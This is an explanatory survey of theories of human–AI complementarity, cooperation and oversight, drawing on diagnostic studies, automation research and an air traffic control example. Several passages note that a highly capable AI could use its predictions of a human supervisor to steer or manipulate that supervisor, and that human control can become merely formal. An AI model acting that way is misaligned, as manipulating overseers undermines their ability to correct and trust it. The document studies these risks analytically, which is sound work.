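# Theories of complementarity and cooperation between humans and highly capable AI

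## What complementarity and cooperation mean, and what a theory of them must explain

Human–AI complementarity means that a person and an AI system together do better than either does alone. Researchers have studied it mostly in decisions that have a right answer, such as whether a scan shows a fracture. A related literature, rooted in game theory, studies cooperation, in which parties with their own aims all gain by acting together. AI systems have overtaken specialists at a growing number of tasks. For both lines of research, it is now unclear how much there is to gain from a partnership when one partner is far more capable than the other.

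### A doctor and a diagnostic AI

Suppose a doctor checks a spinal X-ray for fractures and gives an answer, then sees an AI's answer for the same image and makes a final decision. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, analysed seven clinical studies that followed this procedure. In the X-ray study, the doctors alone were right 79% of the time and the AI 78%, while the doctors' final decisions were right 88% of the time. Much of that gain came from how the doctors settled disagreements with the AI. They overruled it 54 times and were right 45 of those times.

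The result is different when the AI is stronger. In another of the seven studies, clinicians read electrocardiograms, which are tracings of the heart's electrical activity, with advice from a simulated AI. The clinicians alone were right 59% of the time, the AI 70%, and the clinicians with the AI 66%. The advice helped them, but they would have been right more often if they had accepted every answer the AI gave. They overruled it 173 times and were right in only 71 of those cases. Campagner and colleagues call this kind of result a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI erodes human correction. But these clinicians seem to have held too firmly to their own judgement, since they kept their first answer about two-thirds of the time when they and the AI disagreed.

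The weaker partner could still have helped. In about one reading in ten, the clinician was right at first and the AI was wrong, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have reached 80%.

An AI could be better than the doctor on every kind of case, detecting more of the sick and clearing more of the healthy. Paul Meehl, a psychologist who compared clinicians with statistical formulas in the 1950s, discussed this condition and pointed out that it leaves room for exceptions, known as "broken leg" cases. A formula may predict very well whether someone goes to the cinema on Fridays, but an observer who knows that the person broke a leg on Thursday will still predict better that week. Choosing between the doctor's answer and the AI's becomes pointless only when the AI is right on every case the doctor gets right. Otherwise, the doctor has to find the exceptions, which gets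 harder as they become rarer.

### Complementarity, augmentation and cooperation

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, give the standard formal definition. Write *L* for the average error on a set of cases. Complementarity holds when

*L*(team) < min { *L*(human), *L*(AI) }.

Augmentation is the weaker condition *L*(team) < *L*(human), meaning that the human does better with AI than alone, whether or not the AI alone would do better still. Complementarity therefore always includes augmentation, but augmentation often occurs on its own. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found augmentation without complementarity on average across 106 experiments. They call complementarity "human–AI synergy".

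Physicians assisted by AI can do better than physicians without it but worse than the AI alone. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave difficult kidney cases to 97 physicians. Those without AI included the correct diagnosis among their top three 37.2% of the time, compared with 57.5% for those who saw suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-5. GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%.

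That is a large improvement for the doctors, but *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that a person can achieve augmentation simply by copying a more accurate AI, which leaves open why the person should be involved at all. One answer is that law, ethics or safety may rule out full automation, in which case augmentation is the right thing to measure.

Two parties cooperate when they act so that each ends up better off by its own standards than if they had acted separately. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) similarly defines problems of cooperation as ones in which agents could improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so. Unlike complementarity, cooperation requires each party, or whoever it acts for, to have something at stake. A fracture detector has no welfare in any ordinary sense, so the doctors with the X-rays achieved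 complementarity without cooperating with it. Augmentation could also leave doctors worse off, for example if a hospital imposed a tool that raised accuracy but gave them longer hours and more of the blame.

Cooperation can equally occur without either of the others. Suppose an AI exactly as accurate as the doctor takes over the electrocardiograms for a fee. Accuracy stays where it was, the doctor gains an afternoon with patients, and the AI's owner gets paid. (Measured by patients treated per week, the same bargain might count as complementarity. The term means little until someone has said what "better" refers to.)

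Even with a measure fixed, meeting the formal definition shows little. Ferrario and colleagues note that two very poor judges meet it if they do slightly better together than either does alone, and that it ignores the size of the gain and the time it took. Applying the definition also requires knowing the right answers, so nobody can use it when making a decision.

### How capable AI is in December 2026

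On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was found with the company's AI, Claude, and written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Eleven days before the release, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) had reported that its newest models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. In medicine, Revell's *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (2026) described a system more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases, so the case of a doctor working with a more accurate AI is no longer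 hypothetical.

### Five kinds of capability gap

An AI can be more capable than a human in at least five ways: it can be more accurate, work faster, run as more copies, hold more information, or better predict what the other party will do. It can improve in one of these ways without improving in the others, and each kind of improvement could undermine different theories.

In the electrocardiogram study, the partners differ in accuracy. That gap weakens theories that attribute the joint gain to differences in the partners' errors, because a more accurate partner leaves fewer mistakes for the other to correct.

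Even a person with excellent judgement may be too slow to supervise an AI. Anthropic reported that its models put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours. A supervisor who has to approve each step of such work will either slow it down or stop reading closely. Any theory in which the human steps in at the right moment assumes there is time to do so.

The Fermat project also used 1,000 AI agents working in parallel, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, and another project coordinated more than 1,000 over eight days to build a prototype operating system. Copies are a problem for economic theories in particular, because the classic argument that a weaker party always has something worth trading depends on the stronger party's time being scarce. Cheap copies make it less scarce. Theories of joint judgement have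 barely addressed many AIs working together. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) observes that existing formal work focuses on one human and one AI.

Either the human or the AI may have information the other lacks. The radio report *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (KIOS, 2026) described a study in which an OpenAI model outperformed two experienced physicians on real emergency cases. The model worked from text alone, whereas a doctor at the bedside also sees and hears the patient. Theories that rest on something only the human knows, such as a symptom or the human's own wishes, can hold even when the AI is much more accurate, but they fail if the AI can get the same knowledge another way.

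A gap in the ability to predict the other party is the hardest kind to see in test scores. An AI that can forecast how a particular doctor will react to a recommendation can word it so that the doctor accepts it. This ability makes coordination easier when partners want the same thing, but it allows manipulation when their aims differ. Dafoe and colleagues warn that some cooperative capabilities are close to coercive ones. Predictive ability poses the greatest problem for theories of bargaining and oversight, because a bluff or a surprise inspection is of little use against a party that expects it.

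### Licklider's interim

The idea of a partnership between unlike minds is older than any of these systems. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) borrowed the term "symbiosis" from biology, where the fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it depend on each other. In 1957 Licklider had kept a record of his own day as a technical worker. He found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. He therefore proposed that people would set goals, form hypotheses and judge results, while computers would do the routine work in between.

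Licklider expected this symbiosis to be temporary. He conceded that machines would probably outdo the brain at most of its functions eventually, but predicted a "fairly long interim" in which people and computers would make the main intellectual advances together. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would become capable of much military problem-solving on their own around 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left five years to develop the symbiosis and 15 to use it, though he said the 15 might be "10 or 500". He based his case for the partnership on a contrast between flexible people and single-minded machines bound by their programming. That contrast is much less accurate now, so a modern theory needs a better basis.

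### Six questions for a formal account

Such a theory must first explain where the joint gain comes from. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration*, trace it to partners having different information or processing the same information differently. In one of their experiments, an AI estimated house prices from a table of data, while the human participants also saw a photograph of the house. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, express the AI's contribution as a formula. If *v* is the reduction in expected loss that a body of information allows when someone uses it perfectly, the AI adds *v*(human and AI) − *v*(human). From this they subtract whatever the person loses by using the advice badly. So an AI that performs excellently alone can add almost nothing to a person who already has the same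 evidence.

A theory must also explain who does what. The partners may both judge every case and combine their answers, divide the work into parts, or follow a deferral rule that assigns each case to one of them. The division of work in the Riemann proof was very different from Licklider's. By Alpöge's account, Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and software checked the steps. Human experts had vetted the formal statement to be proved.

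Partners must also understand each other well enough to coordinate. Dafoe and colleagues ask whether a self-driving car will understand a police officer's wave, and whether it can show other drivers why it is standing idle in a narrow car park. People handle such situations using common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that partners share and know they share. It is uncertain how much common ground is possible when one partner's reasoning is too long or too strange for the other to follow.

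A theory must explain whose goals count and how the AI learns them. An accuracy score hides this question because it treats a missed fracture and a needless scan as the same error. The patient, doctor and insurer may weigh those errors quite differently, and the AI's developer has interests too. Licklider wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years", but did not take the question further.

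A fifth problem is how the weaker party can rely on what it cannot judge. In the kidney trial, physicians were initially wrong on 178 answers that GPT-5 got right. They corrected 85 of them and left the rest unchanged, apparently because they could not recognise a good suggestion. In mathematics, proof checkers can help with this problem. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that Alpöge published the complete argument before mastering the mathematics around it. Others could accept it because the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed that the theorem proved was the intended one and ran the proof through several independent checkers. Nobody had to be able to produce or even follow the proof to verify it, whereas a doctor who must make a decision the same day has no such checker.

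Finally, a theory must explain what keeps the arrangement in place as both parties change. In the model of Amin and colleagues, if the AI keeps improving and people get no better at using it, the AI alone eventually makes better decisions than people do with any form of assistance from it. Where interests differ, cooperation may also depend on commitments. For example, a driver may make room for another car only if that car commits to moving on. A party that will soon no longer need its partner has less reason to keep such a commitment.

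### What different kinds of evidence can show

A theorem applies to everything that meets its premises, including AI systems nobody has built yet. Campagner and colleagues prove one that fits the electrocardiogram case. Suppose the AI is more accurate than the human, and the final decision follows the two whenever they agree. Then the pair is more accurate than the AI alone exactly when the human is right more often than wrong in overruling it. This is true at any level of AI accuracy. Only evidence about doctors can show whether one could meet this condition against a very accurate AI.

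Models can suggest how AI advice causes harm. Amin and colleagues assume that people treat an AI's advice as new evidence even when it draws on test results they have already seen. They show that, under this assumption, a weak but informative AI can make decisions worse because people count the same evidence twice. A different assumption about behaviour could give a different result.

Experiments can show cause and effect, but only for the people, tasks and AI they test. The kidney trial assigned physicians at random, so the evidence that the suggestions caused the gain is solid, but the cases were written vignettes and the doctors had no long experience with the tool. Such inexperience is common in these studies. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examined the studies behind the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and found that most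 lacked features that help people learn, such as feedback on whether they had been right, so practised teams may do better than the meta-analysis suggests.

Field observation captures the real stakes, habits and workarounds that experiments leave out, and the idea of people and machines as a single "joint cognitive system" came from this kind of work. But many things change at once in a working hospital, so observers struggle to tell which changes the AI caused. Still, a trial that ends after ten vignettes cannot show whether doctors who rely on an AI for years keep the skill to correct it.

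## Theories drawn from observing people at work with machines

The oldest theories of how people and machines should share work come from psychologists and engineers who studied operators in control towers, cockpits and power stations. They watched and interviewed the operators and worked out the causes of accidents. Most of the machines could do only a small part of the operators' work, and some of the researchers' conclusions depend on that limitation.

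One example can carry all of these theories. An air traffic controller handles the aircraft approaching a busy airport. An AI follows the same traffic and, about every three minutes, proposes a new route for one aircraft, to avoid a conflict or shorten a queue. The controller takes about 45 seconds to compare the proposal with the radar picture, then accepts, changes or rejects it. (The figures are invented.)

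### Fitts's list

Air traffic control is also where this literature started. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, drew up a research plan for the board developing new navigation equipment in the United States. The ten psychologists had interviewed controllers and studied how their centres worked, and they wanted to decide which tasks people and machines should do in the future system. Some of their evidence came from the Berlin airlift, where the main limit on traffic had been pilots' inability to stay three or four minutes apart along the air corridors.

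They compared the abilities of people with those of the machines of the day. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint the comparison, which has 11 entries:

| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding fast, and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine work |
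| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

This list led to a method that engineers call function allocation. The method divides work into single functions, such as detecting a conflict between two flight paths, and assigns each to whichever party performs it better. The joint gain is the sum of the improvements in each function. In the example, the AI calculates routes because that takes deduction and attention to many aircraft at once. The controller still handles work that takes judgement and improvisation, such as responding when a pilot reports a sick passenger.

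The method assumes that work divides into separate functions, that we know whether people or machines do each one better, and that reassigning one doesn't change the others. Fitts and colleagues qualified the second assumption by warning that nobody could foresee what machines would later be able to do. Many of the advantages their list gave to people have since disappeared. By 2011, de Winter and Dodou could point to computers that beat people at chess and, in some conditions, at lip-reading and recognising faces. Machine learning had also given computers a form of inductive reasoning.

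De Winter and Dodou still defend the list. They think it captures the main regularity of automation: a function should go to the machine if the machine is better at it and otherwise stay with the person. That rule can survive any advance in AI, but only because it does not specify who is better at what. As AI improves, entries move from the person's column to the machine's, leaving the person with fewer functions.

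In 1962, Fitts reasoned that if psychologists understood how a person performs a function, they would have a mathematical model of it, and engineers could presumably build a machine that did it as well or better. Any remaining human advantage would then reflect gaps in psychology. Modern AI systems have reached the same result without that understanding, by learning from data to match people at many tasks that psychologists still cannot explain. Fitts also came to regard the attempt to make a list as "trivial and somewhat misleading".

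### Levels and stages of automation

The simplest form of function allocation gives a task wholly to one party. In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a ten-level scale from no automation to full automation. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces it. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto it. At level 10 the computer decides everything without human input. The routing AI is at level 5 if it sends approved routes to the aircraft itself, and at level 4 if the controller has to read them over the radio.

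*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) added types of automation to the levels. It separates gathering information, analysing it, choosing a course of action and carrying it out. A designer can set a different level for each stage, so a single number may not describe the whole system. For example, an airport might let the AI collect and analyse all the radar data but leave the choice of route to the controller.

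The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman also criticizes the scale, but for treating control as a fixed quantity that people lose whenever machines gain it. Shneiderman instead plots automation and human control on separate axes. An AI that calculates every route, and redraws them all when the controller drags one to a new position, would be high on both.

### The objection that automation changes the human's task

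The assumption that a function can change hands without disturbing anything else has drawn the most criticism. Critics call it the "substitution myth". Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, argue that lists of who does what cannot help people and machines coordinate, because automation transforms the way people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. ("MABA-MABA" stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".)

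When air traffic controllers planned routes themselves, the planning taught them where every aircraft was and where it was going. Nobody listed "keeping a picture of the traffic" as a function, because it was a by-product of planning. Once an AI plans the routes, controllers must build that picture some other way or do without it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) made a similar point about industrial plants, arguing that automating a process can expand the problems with its human operator instead of removing them, particularly if the operator remains responsible for abnormal conditions. The operator then has to step in when the situation is at its worst, after hours of having little to do.

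Fitts and colleagues had foreseen much of this. They urged "great caution" in assuming that people could watch over complex automatic machines and take over when one broke down. They wrote that a controller could not decide intelligently in an emergency without having understood the traffic at that moment and for a short time before. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee behind the report, noted in its foreword that readers might dispute the view that people are extremely poor monitors, but added that if the view was right, it might be better to have machines do the monitoring.

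De Winter and Dodou answer the critics by asking what they offer in place of a list. They argue that theories about the whole human–machine system give designers plenty to think about but no way to decide whether to automate a given function, and that these theories are hard to prove wrong. The reply is partly fair, because designers still have to decide whether a person or a machine calculates the route. But the critics are right that separate scores do not predict the joint result. In the electrocardiogram study, nobody could have worked out from the separate scores of the clinicians and the AI that their joint score would fall between the two.

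### Joint cognitive systems

Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, two founders of cognitive systems engineering, responded by studying the person and the machine together as one system. Baxter's *Cognitive Systems Engineering* traces the approach to the spread of computers in the 1970s, when industrial systems were growing more complex and clumsy uses of technology were contributing to failures such as the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island.

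They define a cognitive system as one that changes its behaviour on the basis of experience to achieve "specific anti-entropic ends" (quoted in Bade 2008, *Cognitive systems*). This roughly means keeping things in order when they would otherwise drift into disorder. Elsewhere, Hollnagel defines it more simply as a system that can control what it does. A joint cognitive system is two or more systems considered together, at least one of which is cognitive. Examples include a controller with a pencil and a strip of paper, and an entire airport.

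The system's boundary depends on what the analyst wants to know. Someone studying why air traffic controllers accept bad routes would probably draw it around the controller and the AI. Someone studying why a storm caused four hours of delays would also include the pilots and the neighbouring control centres. Both analysts would ask what the whole system achieves, such as whether the aircraft stay safely apart. Hollnagel and Woods use the term "co-agency" for people and machines acting together in this way, as opposed to interaction between two separate things.

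The mechanism comes from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. To stay in control, a system needs a range of responses as wide as the range of disturbances it faces, a property known as requisite variety. A machine can widen the operator's range of responses. Hollnagel and Woods distinguish machines that work as amplifiers, extending what the operator can perceive and do, from those that work as interpreters, giving the operator an interpretation of the world in place of direct access to it. An air traffic display that projects each aircraft's path five minutes ahead is an amplifier because it helps the controller see where the traffic is heading. An AI that shows only its recommended route is an interpreter, and the controller comes to understand the AI's interpretation better than the traffic itself.

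Hollnagel and Woods expected people to slip from the first use to the second as computers grew more sophisticated. Their warning applies more strongly to a modern AI that can summarise an entire situation in a paragraph. They also wrote in 2005 that machines were not good models of their users and were unlikely to become so in the foreseeable future, and concluded that interfaces which adapt to the user would fail outside narrow settings. That premise no longer holds for an AI that can predict how a controller will react to a message.

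A further assumption is that a joint cognitive system has the same purpose as its human part, which Hollnagel observes is often the case. This is hardly in doubt for a radar screen, which has no objective that could compete with the controller's. An AI trained to minimise delay has an objective of a kind, and it could favour the airline with the most flights even if no controller would.

#### People as the source of resilience

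Researchers in this tradition regard people as the part of the system that copes with unexpected events. Woods (2025), in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, supports this with Michael Rayo and colleagues' re-analysis of 18 aviation incidents and accidents. They traced what the automation did at each point instead of looking for the pilots' mistakes. Automated systems sometimes overrode the crew's attempts to rescue a worsening situation, or masked faults in other automated systems. Sometimes one system compensated for another's fault until the aircraft was even harder to recover. The crews were central to resolving such trouble, mainly by reconfiguring the automation.

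These 18 cases are good evidence of how automation fails. They are weaker evidence that people are generally the source of resilience, because something had gone wrong in all of them, and flights on which the automation quietly prevented an accident are not included. The crews could reconfigure the automation only because aircraft designers had given them the switches and the authority to do it. The cases also show that the human contribution is fragile, because crews often had too little time to work out what the automation was doing, and its failures could leave them even less.

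### Joint activity and common ground

Woods also worked with the psychologist Gary Klein on a more specific account of what partners have to do for each other. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) generalised ideas that the psychologist Herbert Clark developed to explain how people use language together. Its unit of analysis is the joint activity, an extended set of actions by parties who are coordinating with each other.

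In *Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) name four requirements for joint activity between humans and automated agents. The parties must agree, often tacitly, to work together (the "Basic Compact"). They must be able to predict each other reasonably well. Each must be able to redirect the other when conditions or priorities change ("directability"). They must also maintain common ground.

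A party to the Basic Compact must sometimes set aside its own short-term aims for the sake of the joint one, repair misunderstandings when it detects them, and give notice before it drops out. Drivers rushing someone to hospital give such notice when they switch on their hazard lights to warn others that the usual expectations no longer hold. If a sensor failed, the routing AI would give notice by alerting the controller before its routes got worse.

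Common ground, the understanding that partners share, saves effort by letting them communicate in very short messages, but they have to keep renewing it. Klein, Woods and colleagues watched an army exercise in which an important event appeared on a large display that the staff could all see. The brigade commander still could not tell whether one member of staff had noticed it, so he took the time to telephone and check.

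When ice builds up on one wing, an autopilot can correct for the uneven lift without the crew noticing. Once it can no longer compensate, the pilots have to take over an aircraft already in difficulty. The usual remedy is an alarm at a fixed threshold, but it tends to sound either too early and too often or too late. *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) therefore treats two features as central to design. Users must be able to see what a machine is doing and will do next, and to redirect it easily.

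The mechanism is mutual adjustment, in which each party plans around what it expects the other to do and both make the effort to stay predictable. The theory's main assumption about capability appears near the end of the 2004 article, where the authors suggest that machines might one day join a team in the way "a young child or a novice" can. They worried about a partner that took instructions too literally and missed hints. They also warned that a more adaptable machine may be harder to predict, and this warning applies better to current AI.

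#### Interdependence in coactive design

Several of the same researchers turned these ideas into a design method. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues make interdependence the central concept of what they call coactive design, which they contrast with function allocation and with adjusting a machine's autonomy. In an interdependence analysis, the designer asks who could perform each step of the work and who could help, then lists what each party would need to observe, predict or redirect for that help to be possible.

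In the example, the AI can calculate a route without help, but the controller has just heard a pilot hesitate over a simple instruction and suspects that the crew is overloaded. A designer working from a list of functions would just assign routing to the AI. A designer using an interdependence analysis would also give the controller a way to tell the AI "keep it simple for this one", and a preview of the next routes so that the controller can do so in time. The controller's help is optional on a quiet morning but may be essential in a thunderstorm.

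Later work has made the advice more concrete. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, drew 14 rules of thumb from 120 articles and revised them after two groups of practitioners had tried them on real designs. The whole approach depends on one of these rules, that users must be able to spot important patterns at the pace of their work. If they have to respond quickly, they have to detect the pattern even more quickly.

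### Team cognition

Psychologists who study human teams use the concept of a shared mental model, which means that members have compatible expectations about the task and each other, so each can anticipate what a colleague will need. Situation awareness, in the engineer Mica Endsley's well-known account, means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and projecting what will happen next. A team has it when every member has the awareness their own role requires. For example, an air traffic controller and an AI both need to know where a storm is heading, but only the AI needs a fuel estimate for every aircraft.

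These theories take the team as their unit of analysis and explain how it works by the way knowledge and attention spread across its members. The most complete version for AI is *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, *PNAS Nexus*, 2026). They organise their framework around three functions that any group has to perform: reasoning, memory and attention. A fourth set of processes, which they call meta-coordination, determines who does what and who can change those assignments.

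Teams work well when members know who knows what, an arrangement psychologists call transactive memory. An AI could store records of every previous storm at the airport and retrieve the three most like today's, while the controller remembers that the new taxiway makes one of them a poor guide. To share the work of attention, the AI scans all the traffic and raises alerts, and the controller handles the ambiguous ones. In reasoning, the AI lays out options and flags inconsistencies, while people set the goals and approve the consequential decisions.

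The framework depends on people having an accurate idea of what the AI can and cannot do. Without it, they delegate the wrong things, and either trust the AI too much or abandon it after one visible mistake. Gonzalez and colleagues also report that trust and shared knowledge can be weaker in teams where people are in the minority, which could become a serious limit as companies run thousands of AI agents. Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that much of the evidence for complementarity comes from laboratory studies, small deployments and early prototypes.

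Their table of strengths and weaknesses closely resembles a new Fitts list. So does the summary in *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a 2026 review that credits people with creativity, judgement and social intelligence, and AI with data processing, pattern recognition and tireless performance. Fitts and colleagues listed pattern perception as a human strength. Judgement has stayed in the human column for 75 years, though nobody has defined it well enough to test whether it belongs there. Creativity looks doubtful as a human advantage after Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis.

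Gonzalez and colleagues' entries fall into two kinds. Some are claims about ability, for example that people are better at noticing weak signals of something unfamiliar, or that AI lacks the know-how that comes from experience. A better AI could make these false. Others are claims about standing, namely that an AI cannot bear responsibility for a collision and that the public has not authorised it to decide whose flight should wait. Greater accuracy does not change either of those, although it may make people less inclined to insist on them.

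### The same controller with a far more capable AI

Now suppose that the AI becomes a hundred times faster and also receives wind measurements from every aircraft in the region and the plans of every neighbouring airport. It can revise its routes every 1.8 seconds instead of every three minutes, but the controller still needs 45 seconds to check each revision. Checking them all would take 25 controllers working without a break, who would also have to coordinate with each other.

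Function allocation can still be applied, and it assigns the checking to the AI as well. The controller is left with emergencies, when lacking a mental picture of the traffic matters most. The method does not reveal this problem because its list of functions does not include maintaining that picture.

In the theory of joint activity, common ground is the first requirement to fail. It must be renewed whenever the situation changes, which takes the human time, and after a few minutes the AI is working from a plan that the controller has never seen. Predictability fails next, because without common ground the controller can't work out what the AI will do. Directability remains only in a formal sense, since the controller can still press a button to stop the AI or reject a route but no longer knows when to press it. The AI's speed gives it no reason to abandon the Basic Compact, but the controller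 would struggle to notice if it did.

Aircraft do not fly a hundred times faster when the AI thinks that much faster, so the airport could tell it to use the extra speed to plan better and keep issuing one proposal every three minutes. This restores the time for checking and would be a sensible design for many uses. Common ground still fails, however, because the controller and the AI are working from different information. Suppose the AI proposes a longer route for an aircraft that seems to have a clear path. In forty-five seconds, the controller can see that the route is longer but cannot work through the wind data and the plans of four other airports that make it better. The controller will usually be wrong to reject such routes, but adds nothing by always accepting them.

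The AI has become a better partner in some respects. Klein, Woods and colleagues listed modelling a teammate's intentions, interpreting signals and managing attention among the hard problems for machines, and this AI might do all three well. It could detect that the controller is tired and show only the two decisions that matter. But the AI can now predict the controller much better than the controller can predict the AI. It can use its predictions of what the controller will notice to inform the controller or to steer them, and the controller would struggle to tell which it was doing.

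People could instead supervise at a higher level. Klein, Woods and colleagues describe policies, meaning explicit limits on a machine's behaviour that people can change while it is running. The controller might require that no two aircraft come closer than a set distance, that none waits longer than 20 minutes and that none enters closed airspace. A simple program can test every route against such limits in far less than 1.8 seconds. The controller then has to predict only that the AI will stay within the limits.

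Policies cover only what somebody thought to write down. A controller who watches the limits also cannot take over 40 aircraft if the AI stops. The airport could keep traffic thin enough for a person to resume control at any time, but it would then give up much of the extra capacity it bought the AI for.

The idea of a joint cognitive system is misleading here, because control is judged by the performance of the whole system. The aircraft land safely and on time, so the system is in control, but its performance would be the same without the controller. To find out whether there is any complementarity, an analyst has to compare the pair with the AI alone. Team cognition fares a little better, because it leaves the person with a question that more speed and data cannot settle, such as whether a full aircraft should wait so that a passenger on another one can make a connection to a funeral.

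### Tool or teammate

Researchers disagree about whether to think of a highly capable AI as a teammate. *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025) collects essays on the question by specialists in the field. The dispute has practical consequences because people design and supervise a teammate differently from a tool.

Supporters of the teammate view point out that AI systems now take the initiative and adapt to what people do, so "tool" is a poor description, since a tool does nothing until someone uses it. If a person and an AI each depend on what the other does next, research on human teams is the obvious source of guidance. Gonzalez and colleagues add that calling an AI a teammate need not imply that it resembles a person, and can help because designers must then specify who has authority over what.

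Shneiderman has been the best-known opponent of designing AI as a teammate. He fears that engineers who set out to build a teammate will give it too much autonomy, and that people will lose control of it as a result. It can also become unclear who is responsible for mistakes. If an AI chooses a bad route and an accident follows, nobody can discipline the AI or take it to court, and calling it a colleague may distract attention from the company that built it.

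*Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* cites an influential definition by Thomas O'Neill and colleagues, under which people and machines form a team only if the people recognise the machine as a team member. By that definition, two controllers could use the same AI in the same way, and only the one who regarded it as a colleague would be on a team. This attitude may well affect performance, but the definition does not help an engineer decide what to build.

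Much of the disagreement disappears if an AI's behaviour is considered separately from its authority and rights. Klein, Woods and colleagues wanted a "team player" to reveal its intentions, accept redirection and give warning before it fails, and an AI can do all of this without having any authority or rights. Jalaeian and colleagues also see no conflict in wanting machines to be both team players and supportive tools. The remaining dispute is about how much an AI should decide without asking.

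Neither metaphor fits well when the capability gap is very large. People normally understand what their tools are for and can tell when the tools are not working, but the controller with the faster AI cannot. Teammates normally need each other. Woods's "First Law of Cooperative Systems" applies to this case: "It's not cooperation, if either you do it all or I do it all." Cooperation here means shared work. In the wider sense, where it means that both sides gain, a controller who hands over everything and enjoys a shorter week could still be cooperating with the AI's owner.

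### Whether human leadership is a finding

One answer to the worry about teammates is to keep the idea of a joint system but put the human in charge. The human factors researcher Wei Xu and colleagues have developed this position under the name "human–AI joint cognitive systems". In *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, Xu (2025) writes that humans "must be the ultimate decision-makers". Gao and colleagues, including Xu, argue that even the most advanced AI agents they can envisage should not have final decision-making authority.

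The wording suggests that both texts stipulate human leadership. "Must" and "should" describe what designers ought to do, and neither text offers a comparison of teams in which a person has the last word with teams in which nobody does. The performance research that Gao and colleagues cite provides little support for the claim. They mention the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found no complementarity on average, and an earlier study in which human–AI teams matched teams of novices but not teams of experts. Xu also lists the possible loss of ultimate human control among the new problems that AI creates, which implies that joint systems do not guarantee human leadership.

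A stipulation can still be justified. Democracies put elected ministers in charge of generals because ministers answer to voters and armies can have interests of their own, not because ministers know more about war. Similar reasons apply to AI, even when the person overseeing it is no more accurate than it is. Somebody has to be accountable for its decisions, and a person who can stop it limits the damage if its objective turns out to be wrong.

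Giving a person the final decision, however, makes results worse whenever that person overrules the AI and is usually wrong to do so, as the clinicians reading electrocardiograms were. Someone who defends human leadership for the sake of accountability should be willing to accept that loss, which with aircraft could include lives, and to say how large a loss would be too much.

More importantly, having the right to decide does not make someone able to do so. Ministers can lead generals partly because they have time to ask questions and independent advisers. The controller who gets a new route every 1.8 seconds has final authority but no practical way to use it. Xu's framework sets out what designers should preserve, but it needs a separate theory of when a person less capable than the AI can exercise control.

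### Generative AI and the limits of automation theory

All of these theories came from observing trained people at work in restricted settings. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, argue that generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, does not fit the conditions under which researchers established the classic effects of automation.

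These theories start from the four-stage model of gathering information, analysing it, choosing and acting. An autopilot or a collision alarm automates some of these stages and leaves the rest to the operator. A chatbot can cover all four in one reply. Someone who asks whether to sign a lease may get the relevant law, an analysis of the contract, a recommendation and a finished letter to the landlord. The standard design advice is to choose a suitable level of automation for each stage, which is hard to do when the product performs them all together.

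The users differ too. Pilots and controllers train for years on a particular system, and regulators decide what they may use it for. By Pak and colleagues' count, nearly a billion people use generative AI, with no training and for any purpose they like. Someone who asks about a lease has probably never seen the system fail on one, and may not recognise a failure.

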